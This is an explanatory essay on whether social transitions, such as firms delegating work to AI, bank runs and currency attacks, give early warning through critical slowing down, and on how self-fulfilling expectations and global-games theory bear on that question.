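# Self-fulfilling expectations and why social transitions may give no slowing-down warning

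## What slowing down is, and the argument that social change can skip it

Critical slowing down is a decline in how fast a system recovers from small disturbances. A lake, a forest or a market may have a stable state, to which it returns after a small disturbance, usually at a fairly steady pace. In some systems that pace drops as outside conditions shift, and it reaches zero just as the stable state vanishes and the system moves abruptly to a different one. Ecologists and climate scientists search their records for this slowing and treat it as an early warning. Economists and other social scientists have looked for it in markets and societies, with less success.

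One explanation for the difference is that people act on what they expect others to do. If firms in an industry come to believe that their competitors are about to hand some kind of work to AI systems, they may hurry to do the same, and the belief comes true even though neither the technology nor its price has changed. Such a change might happen with no slowing down beforehand. This matters for delegation to AI, which means giving AI systems decisions or work that people used to handle, because several writers fear that delegation could pass a point from which it is hard to return, and they would like to know before it does.

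### Stable states, folds and the two statistics

The recovery rate is the speed at which a small disturbance dies away. A system can have unstable states as well as stable ones. In an unstable state, the system is balanced like a pencil on its tip, and the slightest push moves it further away. An unstable state between two stable ones marks how far a disturbance can push the system from a stable state and still have it return. As conditions change, a stable state and the unstable one beside it may move closer, meet and disappear. The point where they meet is called a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation, and past it the system has to move to whatever stable state remains.

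*Social tipping points and Earth systems dynamics* (Bentley and colleagues, 2014) uses a simple equation that shows why recovery slows as a system approaches a tipping point. The equation has a stable state at *a* and an unstable one at *b*. The net push on the system is zero at both points, so when they are close together, the push between them stays small. The recovery rate is proportional to the gap between *a* and *b*, so the recovery time, which is the inverse of the rate, grows without limit as the gap closes.

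Small shocks arrive constantly and overlap, so observers rarely see a single clean recovery and instead use two early-warning statistics. Variance measures how widely a series scatters around its average, and it rises when the effects of old shocks persist and add to those of new ones. Lag-1 autocorrelation is the correlation between successive values, and it moves towards 1 as each value becomes more like the one before. For small disturbances around a single stable state, with recovery rate *r* and readings a time Δ apart, the autocorrelation is e^(−rΔ) and the variance is s²/(2r), where s² is the strength of the shocks.

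Variance and autocorrelation both depend on more than the recovery rate. Bigger shocks also raise the variance, and both can rise for reasons unrelated to stability. Bentley and colleagues discuss a claim that Twitter activity gives early-warning signals before Halloween and Christmas. They point out that everybody knows the dates, and that the surge in holiday messages raises both statistics by itself. Warning signs can also be absent before a shift. Wagener (2012), in *Regime shifts*, describes the sharp rise in return time near a sudden shift of this sort as universal, but warns that other classes of shift give no such sign.

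### An example: firms that look only at current adoption

Let *x* be the share of firms in an industry that delegate some task to AI, say the first reading of contracts, and let it change according to

dx/dt = δ[Λ(k(x − c)) − x], where Λ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A firm reconsiders every two years on average, so δ = 0.5 a year. When it does, it looks at the share of other firms that delegate now, *x*. The logistic function Λ gives the share of reconsidering firms that choose to delegate. It equals one half when *x* equals *c*, so *c* is the share of other firms that must delegate to make delegation attractive to the median firm. The parameter k = 6 sets how sharply Λ rises as *x* passes *c*. As tools get better or cheaper, *c* gradually falls.

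Adoption rests where x = Λ(k(x − c)), which rearranges to c = x − ln(x/(1 − x))/k. Differentiating the equation at such a point gives a recovery rate of δ[1 − kx(1 − x)]. If an accident pushes extra firms into delegating, the 1 represents their drift back as they reconsider, and kx(1 − x) represents other firms following their example in the meantime. At x = 0.05 the second term is 0.285, so imitation offsets a little over a quarter of the drift back. At x = 0.15 it offsets about three quarters. When the term reaches 1, there is no net recovery and the system is at the fold. Since x(1 − x) never exceeds a quarter, a fold requires k to be above 4. If firms' choices depended only weakly on one another, k would be lower and delegation would increase smoothly.

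| Threshold c | Adoption x | Recovery rate | Time to lose half a disturbance | Quarterly autocorrelation | Variance (first row = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.541 | 0.05 | 0.715δ = 0.36 a year | 1.9 years | 0.91 | 1 |
| 0.439 | 0.15 | 0.235δ = 0.12 a year | 5.9 years | 0.97 | 3.0 |
| 0.431 (fold) | 0.21 | 0 | no recovery | 1.00 | no finite value |

Just past the fold, the only remaining stable state is x = 0.96. The stable state jumps, but adoption would still take years to reach it because firms reconsider so rarely. A small reversal in *c* does not undo the change, because the high state survives until *c* has climbed back to 0.569, where adoption drops from 0.79 towards 0.04.

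This is a textbook case of critical slowing down, but it would still make a poor warning. The quarterly autocorrelation starts at 0.91, because firms change their minds slowly even when nothing is wrong, and it can rise by only 0.09. Five years of quarterly readings give 20 observations. With that many, the usual large-sample formula gives an autocorrelation of 0.91 a standard error of about 0.09, which is more than the difference between the first two rows. Annual readings have a wider gap between the two values (0.70 and 0.89), but five years would provide only five of them. If *c* fell by 0.02 a year, it would take about five years to go from its value in the first row to its value in the second, and then only about five months, less than two quarters, to reach the fold. The variance looks more promising because it triples, provided the shocks themselves stay the same size.

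So a missing signal may mean only that the record was too short. According to the argument about expectations, there may be no signal to find even in a longer record.

### The argument and its two conclusions

Real firms look ahead as well as around them. From there the argument runs:

1. Variance and lag-1 autocorrelation give warning by rising when the recovery rate of a stable state falls.
2. Delegation pays a firm more when other firms delegate.
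3. Firms, investors, workers and states respond to what they expect others to do.
4. A change in beliefs alone can therefore move the system from one equilibrium to another.
5. The recovery rate need not have fallen before such a move.

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing their own choice alone. Economists call the second premise strategic complementarity. A self-fulfilling expectation is a belief about others that leads people to act in ways that make it true. The move in the fourth premise is called expectation-driven switching. It happens while fundamentals stay the same. Fundamentals are the costs and technical capabilities that determine payoffs independently of anyone's beliefs.

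The mechanism appears if firms in the example respond to the share *e* that they expect to delegate, rather than the share they see, so that dx/dt = δ[Λ(k(e − c)) − x]. At c = 0.541, far from the fold, if everybody expects 5 per cent to delegate, 5 per cent do. Suppose that a product launch or a widely quoted forecast then persuades everybody to expect 89 per cent. Of the firms that reconsider, 89 per cent now choose to delegate, so *x* rises and the new expectation comes true, although *c* has not changed. After about 2.3 years *x* passes 0.63, the unstable state at this value of *c*. From then on, *x* would keep rising to 0.89 even if firms responded only to the current share.

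The record before the change of mind would contain no sign of it. As long as a passing dip in *x* doesn't change *e*, nobody imitates the dip, disturbances die away at the full rate δ, and the quarterly autocorrelation stays at 0.88 whatever the value of *c*. In the first version of the example, the feedback that produces slowing down depends on firms watching the current count. If they don't watch it, the slowing down disappears, though the two equilibria remain.

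However, beliefs can select only among equilibria that exist, and in the example two stable ones exist only while *c* lies between 0.431 and 0.569. The first firms to move would also spend those 2.3 years delegating in an industry that mostly did not, perhaps at a loss, so a clear-headed firm would join only if it expected the others to follow soon enough. The fourth premise needs the most defending.

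If the premises hold, a lack of slowing down does not prove safety. This weak conclusion is hard to dispute because it requires only that one route to sudden change bypass the fold. Noise or rapidly changing conditions would provide such a route even if expectations did not.

The strong conclusion, that slowing down will usually be absent before social transitions, is a claim about frequency, and none of the five premises is about frequency. "Need not have fallen" is compatible with "nearly always falls". Supporting the strong conclusion would require showing that beliefs tend to shift while the old state is still sturdy, and there is reason to suspect the opposite. At c = 0.541, a shared expectation has to rise from 5 per cent to above 63 per cent before it can sustain itself, while at c = 0.439 it has to rise only from 15 per cent to above 29 per cent. Smaller shifts in belief are presumably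 more likely, so even expectation-driven switching may cluster near the fold, where firms that watch the current count would already be slowing the recovery.

How people form their forecasts also matters. People with adaptive expectations, who forecast from past or current values, behave much like the firms in the table, so some researchers look for slowing down in social change. Global Tipping Points' *Predicting tipping points* (2023) extends the method to social transitions, uses the shift to electric vehicles as its case study, and claims only that the signals precede tipping "in some circumstances". It is reasonable to look for slowing down among car buyers, since many presumably judge electric vehicles by the chargers and resale prices they see today.

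### Where the argument came from

The argument seems to have first appeared in a passage of *Complex Methods in Economics*, a preliminary draft from October 2011 by Bolt, Demertzis and colleagues (2011), economists at the Dutch central bank and the University of Amsterdam. They computed the two statistics for stock indices and house prices around well-known turning points and found no distinctive rise. They offered two reasons. First, the techniques suit smooth, deterministic systems, whereas economic series contain a lot of random movement. Second, self-fulfilment plays an important part in economic series but not in the series that natural scientists study. In either case, they wrote, a series would tip before the statistics reached their warning values.

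They mention self-fulfilment only once more in the draft, a little earlier, where they repeat a point from a 2006 paper by Oh and colleagues that crises can come quickly, before fundamentals have deteriorated for long. That point is directed at an older kind of warning system, which tracks fundamentals such as debt and reserves. Their conclusion leaves out self-fulfilment and relies on noise for the explanation.

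The draft's own simulations also support noise. Without shocks, a slow change in one parameter moved the model housing market from one state to another. With shocks a tenth of the size estimated from the data, the market jumped early or switched back and forth. Bolt and colleagues ran no comparable test of self-fulfilment, and their model is not well suited to one because its house buyers have adaptive expectations. They forecast from past prices and switch between two forecasting rules according to which has lately earned more. The data favoured two distinct rules over one, which is some evidence about how people in housing markets forecast, and fits the first version of the delegation example better than the second.

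Three years later Bentley and colleagues published a broader caution. They were optimistic about early-warning signals for societies but warned against carrying them over directly from nature, since people's reactions may lack the smooth restoring forces that the method depends on. Their historical example is the number of English banks, which grew by about 2.7 per cent a year for over 150 years until 1810, then shrank by about 1.2 per cent a year for two centuries, with "seemingly no" early warning. Their evidence for the lack of warning is only that no observer at the time recorded anything remarkable, and a contemporary could easily have missed a falling recovery rate in a count of banks. They come closer to the argument when they remark that knowledge of a tipping point may alter how a financial crisis unfolds without making it more predictable. All this supports the weak conclusion,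 but they do not assert the strong one, and they suggest that researchers study networks and individual thresholds for change instead.

### Why people want such a warning for AI

Much of the interest comes from gradual disempowerment, an idea Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced in 2025. They argue that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems take over the work that made human participation necessary. For instance, a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent citizens whose labour it no longer needs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises such scenarios, recounts how Kulveit and colleagues contrast the idea with older accounts in which AI systems seize control suddenly.

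With no seizure of power to watch for, people ask what else would show that the process had gone too far. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of disempowerment spirals compares such a spiral to a bank failure, slow and then all at once, and adds that nobody can tell whether an organisation can still do something until it tries. A recovery rate is attractive for this reason, because outages and other small interruptions of AI services repeatedly test the ability to do without them, at low stakes.

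*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) comes closest to proposing slowing-down indicators for it. The paper's model links human capability, the share of tasks delegated, and AI capability *K*, on a scale where 1 is full human skill. In simulations, human capability collapses once *K* passes about 0.85. The discussion section suggests that monitoring critical slowing down and variance in measures of AI-dependent skills could give advance warning.

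Park and colleagues' equations do imply some slowing. Near the state of full skill and no delegation, a small rise in delegation dies away at a rate proportional to 1 − K, which falls from 0.5 at K = 0.5 to 0.15 at K = 0.85. But the rate is still above zero when the collapse comes. They explain that random fluctuations push the simulated people into collapse before the stable state disappears, so anyone waiting for the statistics to reach their limit would wait too long. Their conversion of benchmark scores also puts GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023, which leaves little time for a warning. They call the threshold a hypothesis, and they propose the monitoring but do not attempt it.

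*Human Values Matter* (2026) measures slowing down in simulated communities of language models with different values. It compares lag-1 autocorrelation across the communities and treats a lower figure (0.958 in one, against 0.985 in another) as a sign of faster recovery. The result concerns the stability of the simulated communities, and nobody appears to have computed slowing-down statistics on records of people delegating to AI.

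Some models of AI adoption have folds, and in these the statistics should have something to detect. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026), reliance on AI erodes skill, and eroded skill makes AI more attractive. As the benefit of AI rises, adoption stays low up to a fold and then jumps. It comes back down only when the benefit falls below the level at which it jumped. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) finds folds through a similar mechanism. People in both models copy peers whose work is currently successful, much as the firms in the table follow the current count. Lambiotte states that the people in the model do not anticipate what they would earn after switching, and lists forward-looking decisions among the extensions still to be made.

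## Bank runs, currency attacks and coordination games

The premise that most needs defending is that a change in beliefs alone can move people from one equilibrium to another. Economists have developed this idea most carefully for banks and currencies, where the dates of collapses and the sums involved are on record. The main objection to the premise comes from the same work.

### How depositors can sink a bank by expecting it to fail

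A bank lets people withdraw their deposits at any time but invests the money in loans and other assets that pay in full only later. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) showed that this mismatch makes banks useful but also leaves them open to runs.

Suppose 100 depositors each put 1 into a bank. The bank's assets are worth 1 per unit if it sells them early and 1.5 if it holds them until later. A depositor may withdraw 1.1 early, or wait and share whatever is left. Twenty-five depositors will need cash early, but nobody knows in advance which ones. Someone who owned the assets directly would get only 1 by selling early, so the bank is insuring its depositors against that risk. But if all 100 withdrew early, the bank would owe 110 and could raise only 100.

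If *n* depositors withdraw, the bank sells assets worth 1.1*n*, and each person who waits later receives 1.5(100 − 1.1*n*)/(100 − *n*). A depositor who doesn't need the money early compares that amount with the 1.1 they would get by withdrawing now. The last column shows the same bank after its prospects have worsened, when each unit of its assets will be worth only 1.2 later instead of 1.5.

| Depositors who withdraw | Payment for waiting, assets worth 1.5 later | Payment for waiting, assets worth 1.2 later |
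|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.45 | 1.16 |
| 30 | 1.44 | 1.15 |
| 46 | 1.37 | 1.098 |
| 72 | 1.11 | 0.89 |
| 73 | 1.09 | 0.88 |
| 91 | 0 | 0 |

In the healthier bank, waiting is better until about 73 people withdraw. In general, the tipping share is (R − r)/(r(R − 1)), where *r* is the early payment and *R* is the later value of the assets (Diamond 2007, *Banks and Liquidity Creation*). For this bank, it is 0.727.

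Each withdrawal leaves less for those who wait, so withdrawing becomes more attractive relative to waiting as more people do it. This strategic complementarity creates two equilibria, even though the bank's assets are the same in both. In one, 25 people withdraw and the other 75 get 1.45 each. In the other, all 100 try to withdraw, and the bank pays the first 90 in full before it runs out of money. Nobody could do better by waiting, because the bank would have nothing left to pay them.

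If five people withdraw by mistake, the payment for waiting falls from 1.45 to 1.44, and nobody has a reason to follow them. In the weaker bank, the tipping point is 46 withdrawals, so the number of extra withdrawals it can withstand has fallen from 47 to 20. Five mistaken withdrawals still bring no followers, so a record of small disturbances would give no sign of the danger, even though the margin has more than halved. Someone who knew what the bank's assets were worth could easily calculate that margin.

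Both equilibria are stable against small changes in what depositors expect. Diamond concludes that a run on a trusted bank has to start with something that nearly all depositors see and believe the others have seen. A false newspaper story could start one, because even readers who know it is false may expect others to act on it. Diamond and Dybvig list several possible triggers, including a bad earnings report, a run at another bank and even sunspots, which became economists' shorthand for an event that matters only because people react to it.

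Two defences follow from the same logic. The bank can announce that it will stop paying after, say, the 25th withdrawal, which guarantees enough money for those who wait. Or the government can insure the deposits. If depositors believe either promise, nobody runs, and in this simple example keeping the promise costs nothing.

### Silicon Valley Bank

On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, announced a $1.8 billion loss and a plan to raise capital (Hewlett 2023). Uninsured depositors took this as a sign of distress, according to Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision (Fox Business, *Silicon Valley Bank*). The next day, depositors tried to withdraw about $42 billion within eight hours, roughly a quarter of the bank's $166 billion in deposits, according to the state's bank regulator, the Department of Financial Protection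 and Innovation (DFPI 2023). By the close of business the bank was about $958 million short of cash.

The requests continued overnight. Barr (2025) recounts in *Managing Financial Crises* that managers expected more than $100 billion of further withdrawals the next day. On the morning of the run, the bank had more than $150 billion in uninsured deposits but had set aside only a little over $5 billion in collateral for emergency loans. The regulator closed the bank on March 10.

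Earlier runs were slower. The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* records that Continental Illinois lost 30 per cent of its deposits over ten days in 1984, and Washington Mutual about 10 per cent over 16 days in 2008. Insurance covered 74 per cent of deposits at Washington Mutual but only 6 per cent at Silicon Valley Bank.

The bank was already weak when a public announcement set off the run, so this was not a pure panic. The DFPI order closing the bank described it as having been in "sound financial condition" until March 9. But two months later the same regulator reported that the bank had been slow to fix problems that supervisors had pointed out, and that rising interest rates had cut the value of its investments. Barr calls the bank's failure a textbook case of mismanagement and notes that the bank had failed its own internal tests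 of whether it could meet withdrawals.

### Fundamentals and panic in the wider record

*Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) used confidential records of payments between more than 600 US banks to look for other runs that month. It counted a run when a bank's net outflow in a day was more than five standard deviations beyond its usual level. Twenty-two banks met this test, though only two failed. The extremes of the distribution showed no notable movement in January and February, then dropped suddenly. If payments at many banks had been growing more erratic, the extremes should have spread before the drop. There was no sign of such a build-up, though this is only a rough check because it pools the banks and does not measure autocorrelation.

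The 22 banks that suffered runs had less capital, less cash and more uninsured deposits on average than the others, but in Cipriani and colleagues' best statistical model their average run probability was only 10.9 per cent, against 3.3 per cent for the rest. Nine of the 22 were not in the worst tenth on any of four measures of weakness, while 185 of the 602 banks that escaped runs were in the worst tenth on at least one. Publicly traded banks had runs far more often than private ones (7.6 per cent against 1.0), and the difference remained after adjusting for their balance sheets. Cipriani and colleagues call the variation they could not explain "largely a sun spot outcome". In the summary of their 2026 revision, they still say that both fundamentals and coordination through public signals played a role.

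Evidence from a much longer period gives more weight to fundamentals. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, used language models to search old newspapers and found 3,984 runs on American banks between 1863 and 1934. Weak banks suffered more runs, but most runs did not end in failure. Among the weakest tenth of banks, 59 per cent of those hit by a run failed, whereas those in the strongest tenth seldom did. They also identified 53 runs on national banks that newspapers blamed on misinformation or confusion. About six of these banks (11 per cent) failed, and those were weak or fraudulent. They conclude that the evidence tempers the view that small shocks can tip a healthy system into a bad equilibrium.

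That is good evidence against one version of the self-fulfilling story, in which any bank can fail on any day. It is weaker evidence that healthy banks had only one equilibrium. In 28 per cent of the runs that banks survived, they temporarily stopped paying out, which is the defence that Diamond and Dybvig's model supports. Other banks survived with loans from neighbouring banks. A bank in 1893 also had days to arrange such help, while Silicon Valley Bank had one night. Correia and colleagues find that balance sheets alone predict runs rather poorly, and that predictions improve a good deal when they add news about the stock market, local business failures and runs on other banks in the same city.

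### Two different accounts of a currency attack

Currency crises look like bank runs. A government fixes the price of its currency by promising to exchange it for foreign money from its reserves, and speculators suddenly buy all the reserves that remain. Two different theories explain this final rush, and only one involves a self-fulfilling expectation.

The older theory comes from Paul Krugman's *A Model of Balance-of-Payments Crises* (1979), which Robert Flood and Peter Garber simplified in *Collapsing Exchange-Rate Regimes* (1984). The government covers its deficit by creating μ of new money a year. The public doesn't want to hold the extra money and exchanges it for foreign currency, so the reserves *F* shrink by μ a year. At that pace they would last F/μ years. In Flood and Garber's linear version, people want to hold an amount of money equal to *b* times the price of foreign currency,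 minus *a* times the yearly rise they expect in that price. The attack then comes at

T = F/μ − a/b.

In an example with reserves of 40, money creation of 10 a year, a fixed price of 1, and a = b = 100, the reserves would last four years without an attack. The attack comes after three years, when 10 are left. Once the fixed price ends, foreign currency starts to rise by 10 per cent a year, so people want to hold 10 less of the local money. They exchange it all at once for the last 10 of the reserves.

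The date of the attack follows from what foreign currency would cost if the government let the price float. The floating price would be 0.9 after two years, 1.0 after three and 1.1 after four. Speculators who attacked after two years would pay 1 for currency worth 0.9. If they all waited until year four, the price would jump by 10 per cent, and anyone who had bought the day before would profit. Each speculator would therefore try to buy slightly before the others, which would bring the attack forward to year three, when there is no profit left.

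The model has only one equilibrium, and everybody foresees the collapse. Reserves decline in a straight line and then vanish, with no slowing down and no change in expectations. Interest rates needn't rise beforehand either, because the exchange rate does not jump when the attack comes. Yet anyone who knew the reserves, the rate of money creation and the demand for money could have named the date three years ahead. A sudden collapse without slowing down therefore does not prove that expectations were self-fulfilling or that nobody could have predicted it.

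Maurice Obstfeld's *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features* (1996) contains the other theory. In its simplest example, two traders each hold 6 units of local currency, and attacking costs 1. If the government's reserves run out, foreign currency rises in price by half. The traders cannot exhaust reserves of 20 even together, while either can exhaust reserves of 6 alone. With reserves of 10, an attack succeeds only if both traders join it. Each then buys 5 units, gains 2.5 on them and keeps 1.5 after the cost, whereas a lone attacker loses 1. Both attacking and both holding are therefore equilibria at the same level of reserves.

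Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, call a currency in this middle range "ripe for attack". They point out that by most accounts the European Exchange Rate Mechanism was ripe for at least two years before its crisis in the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year. Obstfeld's theory explains how a collapse could happen on any day in those periods, but not why it happened when it did.

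### The objection from global games

Morris and Shin trace the multiple equilibria to the assumption that everybody knows the fundamentals exactly, knows that everybody else knows them, and so on. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme had shown in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993) that a little private uncertainty can leave just one equilibrium in two-player games. Morris and Shin extended the result to many speculators.

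In the simplest case, attacking costs *c* and wins 1 if the share of people who attack exceeds θ, the strength of the regime. (Here *c* is a cost, not the adoption threshold of the delegation example.) If everybody knows θ and it lies between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria, one in which all attack and one in which nobody does. Now give each person a private reading of θ with a small random error, and no other clue to its value. People attack if their reading is below some cutoff x\*, and the regime falls if its strength is below some level θ\*. The two levels have to fit together:

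1. At strength θ\*, the attack only just matches the strength of the regime, so a share θ\* of people have readings below x\*.
2. A person whose reading is exactly x\* wonders whether the regime is stronger than θ\*. It is stronger if this person's error is smaller than x\* − θ\*. That is the same condition that puts a reading below x\* when the strength is θ\*, so its probability is also θ\*.
3. This person therefore expects the regime to fall with probability 1 − θ\*. At the cutoff, attacking and holding back must be equally good, so 1 − θ\* = c.

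The regime falls when θ is below 1 − c. This threshold does not depend on the size of the errors, so it holds however small they are.

With an attack cost of 0.3, the critical strength is 0.7. If errors in people's readings of the regime's strength are spread evenly up to 0.05 in either direction, people attack when their reading is below 0.72. Nobody attacks at a strength of 0.77. At 0.71, the regime survives because only 60 per cent attack, while at 0.69 it falls because 80 per cent do. Everybody attacks at 0.67.

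People can't all expect calm even when the strength is 0.5. Anyone with a negative reading would attack whatever the others did, since a regime with negative strength falls without any attack. Someone with a reading just above zero has to allow for those attacks and so attacks too, and the same reasoning applies to higher readings, up to 0.72. It works even if nobody has actually seen a negative reading. At a strength of 0.5, everybody knows that the regime could survive if nobody attacked, and everybody knows that everybody knows it, but by Morris and Shin's count this chain breaks at the sixth step. Calm could be an equilibrium only if the chain never broke.

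For any given strength and cost there is only one outcome, so beliefs cannot switch the outcome while fundamentals stay the same. This is a serious problem for the argument about expectations. Beliefs no longer change independently of fundamentals, but they still matter a great deal. At a strength of 0.5, the regime would survive if people trusted one another to hold back.

Despite this objection, there is still no warning. As the strength declines from 0.95 to 0.78, nobody attacks, so the record of attacks shows no sign of the decline. Over a further fall of about a tenth, the crowd goes from nobody attacking to everybody attacking.

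*Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling* (Morris and Shin, 2001) applies global games to bank runs and argues that runs should coincide with weak fundamentals even where beliefs are decisive, because that is when people become pessimistic about each other. Both sides would therefore expect Correia and colleagues' finding that weak banks suffer more runs. A better test is whether public news has more effect than its information about the bank would justify, since people also learn from it what others are thinking. The high rate of runs on publicly traded banks in 2023 fits that prediction, although depositors may also have learned something true about a bank from its share price.

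### Precise public information and the experimental test

The single equilibrium depends on private information being precise enough compared with what everybody can see. Let *p* be the precision of public information, meaning one divided by its variance, and *q* the precision of each person's private reading. Morris and Shin's bank model is sure to have a single equilibrium if

p²(p + q)/(q(p + 2q)) ≤ 2π.

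If public information about the return on the bank's assets has a standard deviation of 0.1, private readings must have a standard deviation of about 0.034 or less to rule out two equilibria. If public information becomes ten times as accurate, private readings must become about a hundred times as accurate. Otherwise people rely on the information they all know everyone has seen, and there may be two equilibria again.

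In *Crises and Prices* (2006), George-Marios Angeletos and Iván Werning build on this by letting people trade an asset on their private information before they decide whether to attack. Everyone sees the price, which reflects what the traders know. In their basic model, doubling the precision of private information quadruples the precision of the price. Better private information, which should secure a single equilibrium, therefore restores several instead. This reply matters most where there is a closely watched price, such as the share price of a listed bank, and it makes expectation-driven switching a possibility again in those cases.

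Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels tested the theory in the laboratory in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004). Groups of 15 people chose repeatedly between a safe option, worth 20 points in some rounds and 50 in others, and a risky one worth *Y* points if enough people chose it, with *Y* varying between 10 and 90. In one version the number of people needed was 15(80 − *Y*)/100, so at *Y* = 40 the risky option paid only if at least six chose it. Some groups saw *Y* itself, while in others each person saw a private number within 10 points of it.

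When private errors are very small, global-game theory predicts that people will take the risk once *Y* reaches 33.3 if the safe option pays 20, and once it reaches 60 if the safe option pays 50. The group would earn the most by taking the risk from 20 and 50 respectively. Most participants followed a threshold, whether they saw *Y* itself or a private number. Groups that saw *Y* settled on thresholds between the most profitable ones and the global-game ones, and groups with private numbers came closer to the global-game ones. The differences between the two kinds of group were small, and the thresholds moved with the payoffs in the direction that global games imply. Public information allows many outcomes in theory, but it did not make the outcome significantly harder to predict.

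So people may behave in a fairly regular way even when several equilibria are possible, which in practice weakens the reply based on precise public information. But these groups learned by playing the same game repeatedly. Depositors at Silicon Valley Bank had no such practice, and neither would an industry deciding for the first time whether to hand over a kind of work.

### What a warning would have to measure

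If there is a single threshold at 1 − c, a useful warning requires estimating how far the regime's strength is above it. This means measuring both strength, such as reserves or the value of a bank's assets, and the cost of attacking, c. A regime with a strength of 0.75 is safe when the cost is 0.3 and falls when the cost drops to 0.2, even though its strength is unchanged. DFPI blames digital banking and social media for speeding up the run on Silicon Valley Bank. Easier withdrawals lower the cost of attacking, a change that an observer who tracked only the bank's assets would have missed.

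Beliefs need to be monitored separately, especially where public information is good enough to allow several equilibria. The relevant beliefs are about what other people will do, which an ordinary survey about the state of the bank would not pick up. *Social Media Monitoring to Predict Bank Runs* (2026) analysed 160,000 tweets and found that the mood had worsened significantly before the runs on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank. This signal is useful only if the mood does not worsen just as often around banks that have no run. Public events matter for who sees them as well as for what they reveal. Morris and Shin suggest that the American rescue package for Mexico, announced after the peso crisis began, worked more because it was so public than because of the $40 billion.

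The delegation example shows how little recovery might slow before a threshold of this kind. If all its firms decided at once, with slightly different private estimates of the adoption threshold, the switch would come at 0.5, the middle of the range with two stable states, where delegating and not delegating are symmetric. At that point, firms that watch only the current count would still be at 7 per cent adoption, and their recovery rate would have fallen only from 0.36 a year in the first row of the table to 0.30. The calculation leaves out delay, though, and the firms could not all move on the same afternoon, as speculators can.

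## When expectations can move a slowly changing economy

Depositors can empty a bank in a day, but firms take months or years to hand work over to AI, because they have to choose a supplier, rearrange jobs and retrain people or let them go. In the delegation example, a new expectation took about 2.3 years to become self-sustaining. One could reasonably object, then, that bank runs are a poor guide to slower transitions. When change is slow, people can wait to see whether an expectation is coming true, and where the economy starts may matter much more than what they expect.

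Economists began studying this question around 1990, mostly with models of workers who move between industries. They found that slow change limits the power of expectations, but removes it only when the change is very slow.

### Krugman's overlap

Krugman (1989), in *History vs. Expectations*, describes a country with a traditional sector and a modern one. Workers in the traditional sector always earn 1. Each worker in the modern sector produces more when more people work there, so the modern wage rises with *L*, the share of the workforce in that sector. In his example the modern wage is 1 + β(L − 0.5) with β = 1, so a lone worker there would earn 0.5, and each worker would earn 1.5 if everybody worked there. The economy is in equilibrium if everybody works in the traditional sector, and also if everybody works in the modern one.

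In older theories, workers move gradually towards whichever sector currently pays more, so the modern sector takes over if it starts with more than half of the workforce and dies out if it starts with less. This gradual movement seemed to rule out self-fulfilling expectations. Krugman asked why workers wouldn't move at once. They move gradually because moving is costly, and people who pay to move care about wages for years afterwards. Those wages depend on where other people go, so workers have a reason to base their decisions on where they expect others to go, which can make those expectations self-fulfilling.

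The model works as follows:

1. The cost of moving rises with the speed at which the whole workforce is moving. Workers therefore move at the rate dL/dt = γq, where *q* is the value of being in the modern sector rather than the traditional one, and γ measures how easily the economy adjusts.
2. That value is the sum of all future wage differences, discounted at the interest rate *r*. As with any asset, the return consists of current income plus the change in value: rq = β(L − 0.5) + dq/dt.
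3. *L* changes only gradually, but *q* can jump, because it depends on beliefs about future wages. If workers come to expect that others will move to the modern sector, *q* may go from negative to positive overnight. *L* then starts to rise, although the modern sector still pays less.
4. The belief comes true only if the path that starts from the new *q* ends with everybody in the modern sector. Together, the two equations give d²L/dt² − r(dL/dt) + βγ(L − 0.5) = 0, and the form of the solutions depends on whether r² − 4βγ is positive or negative.

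If r² is greater than 4βγ, only one value of *q* is possible at each *L*, and the starting point determines the outcome. If r² is smaller than 4βγ, the solutions oscillate, and the paths to the two outcomes form interlocking spirals. In a middle range of *L*, which Krugman calls the overlap, one path leads up and another leads down.

A high interest rate makes an overlap less likely because people then care little about what others will do later. A low β does too, because other people's choices then hardly affect wages. When γ is low, wages stay near their current level for a long time whatever people believe, so workers may as well follow current wages.

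With β = 1 and r = 0.1, the overlap vanishes at γ = 0.0025. At that value, at most 1.25 per cent of the workforce moves each year, even when the modern sector's advantage is greatest. This maximum rate is r/8 for any β, as long as the sectors pay equally at L = 0.5. Solving the equations with γ = 0.01 gives an overlap from 0.35 to 0.65. With γ = 0.03, the overlap covers practically the whole range, and the full move from one sector to the other takes about 11 years. A self-fulfilling expectation can therefore drive a change that takes a decade. If an industry could hand a task to AI within a decade or two, that change would also be fast enough for such an expectation to drive it.

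Krugman also describes a case in which monitoring *L* would give no warning. Suppose the modern sector starts with less than half of the workforce, and everybody believes there is a small, constant chance each day that the others will start moving there. If the chance is just large enough to make up for the lower wage, *q* stays at zero and nobody moves. *L* then stays constant until it begins to rise on some random day. Krugman found most stories of this kind "fairly silly", though the model does not rule them out.

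Matsuyama (1991), in *Increasing Returns, Industrialization, and Indeterminacy of Equilibrium*, came to a similar view about a poor country that might industrialise. History alone generally cannot determine where such an economy ends up, and self-fulfilling expectations often make take-off possible. Both models may exaggerate the role of expectations because their workers are so alike. Herrendorf, Valentinyi and Waldmann (1999), in *Ruling Out Multiplicity and Indeterminacy*, argue that differences between people have a stabilising effect, and they illustrate this with a version of Matsuyama's model.

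### When it pays to wait

A more damaging objection is that people may have no reason to move first. Adserà and Ray, in *History and Coordination Failure*, assume that the benefit of having others in a sector arrives after a lag, which can be arbitrarily short. Anyone who moves before the sector has become profitable therefore loses money for a while. If moving later costs no more, each person is better off waiting until returns have risen. Since everybody reasons this way, nobody moves and returns never rise. The starting point therefore determines the outcome, however much people care about the future.

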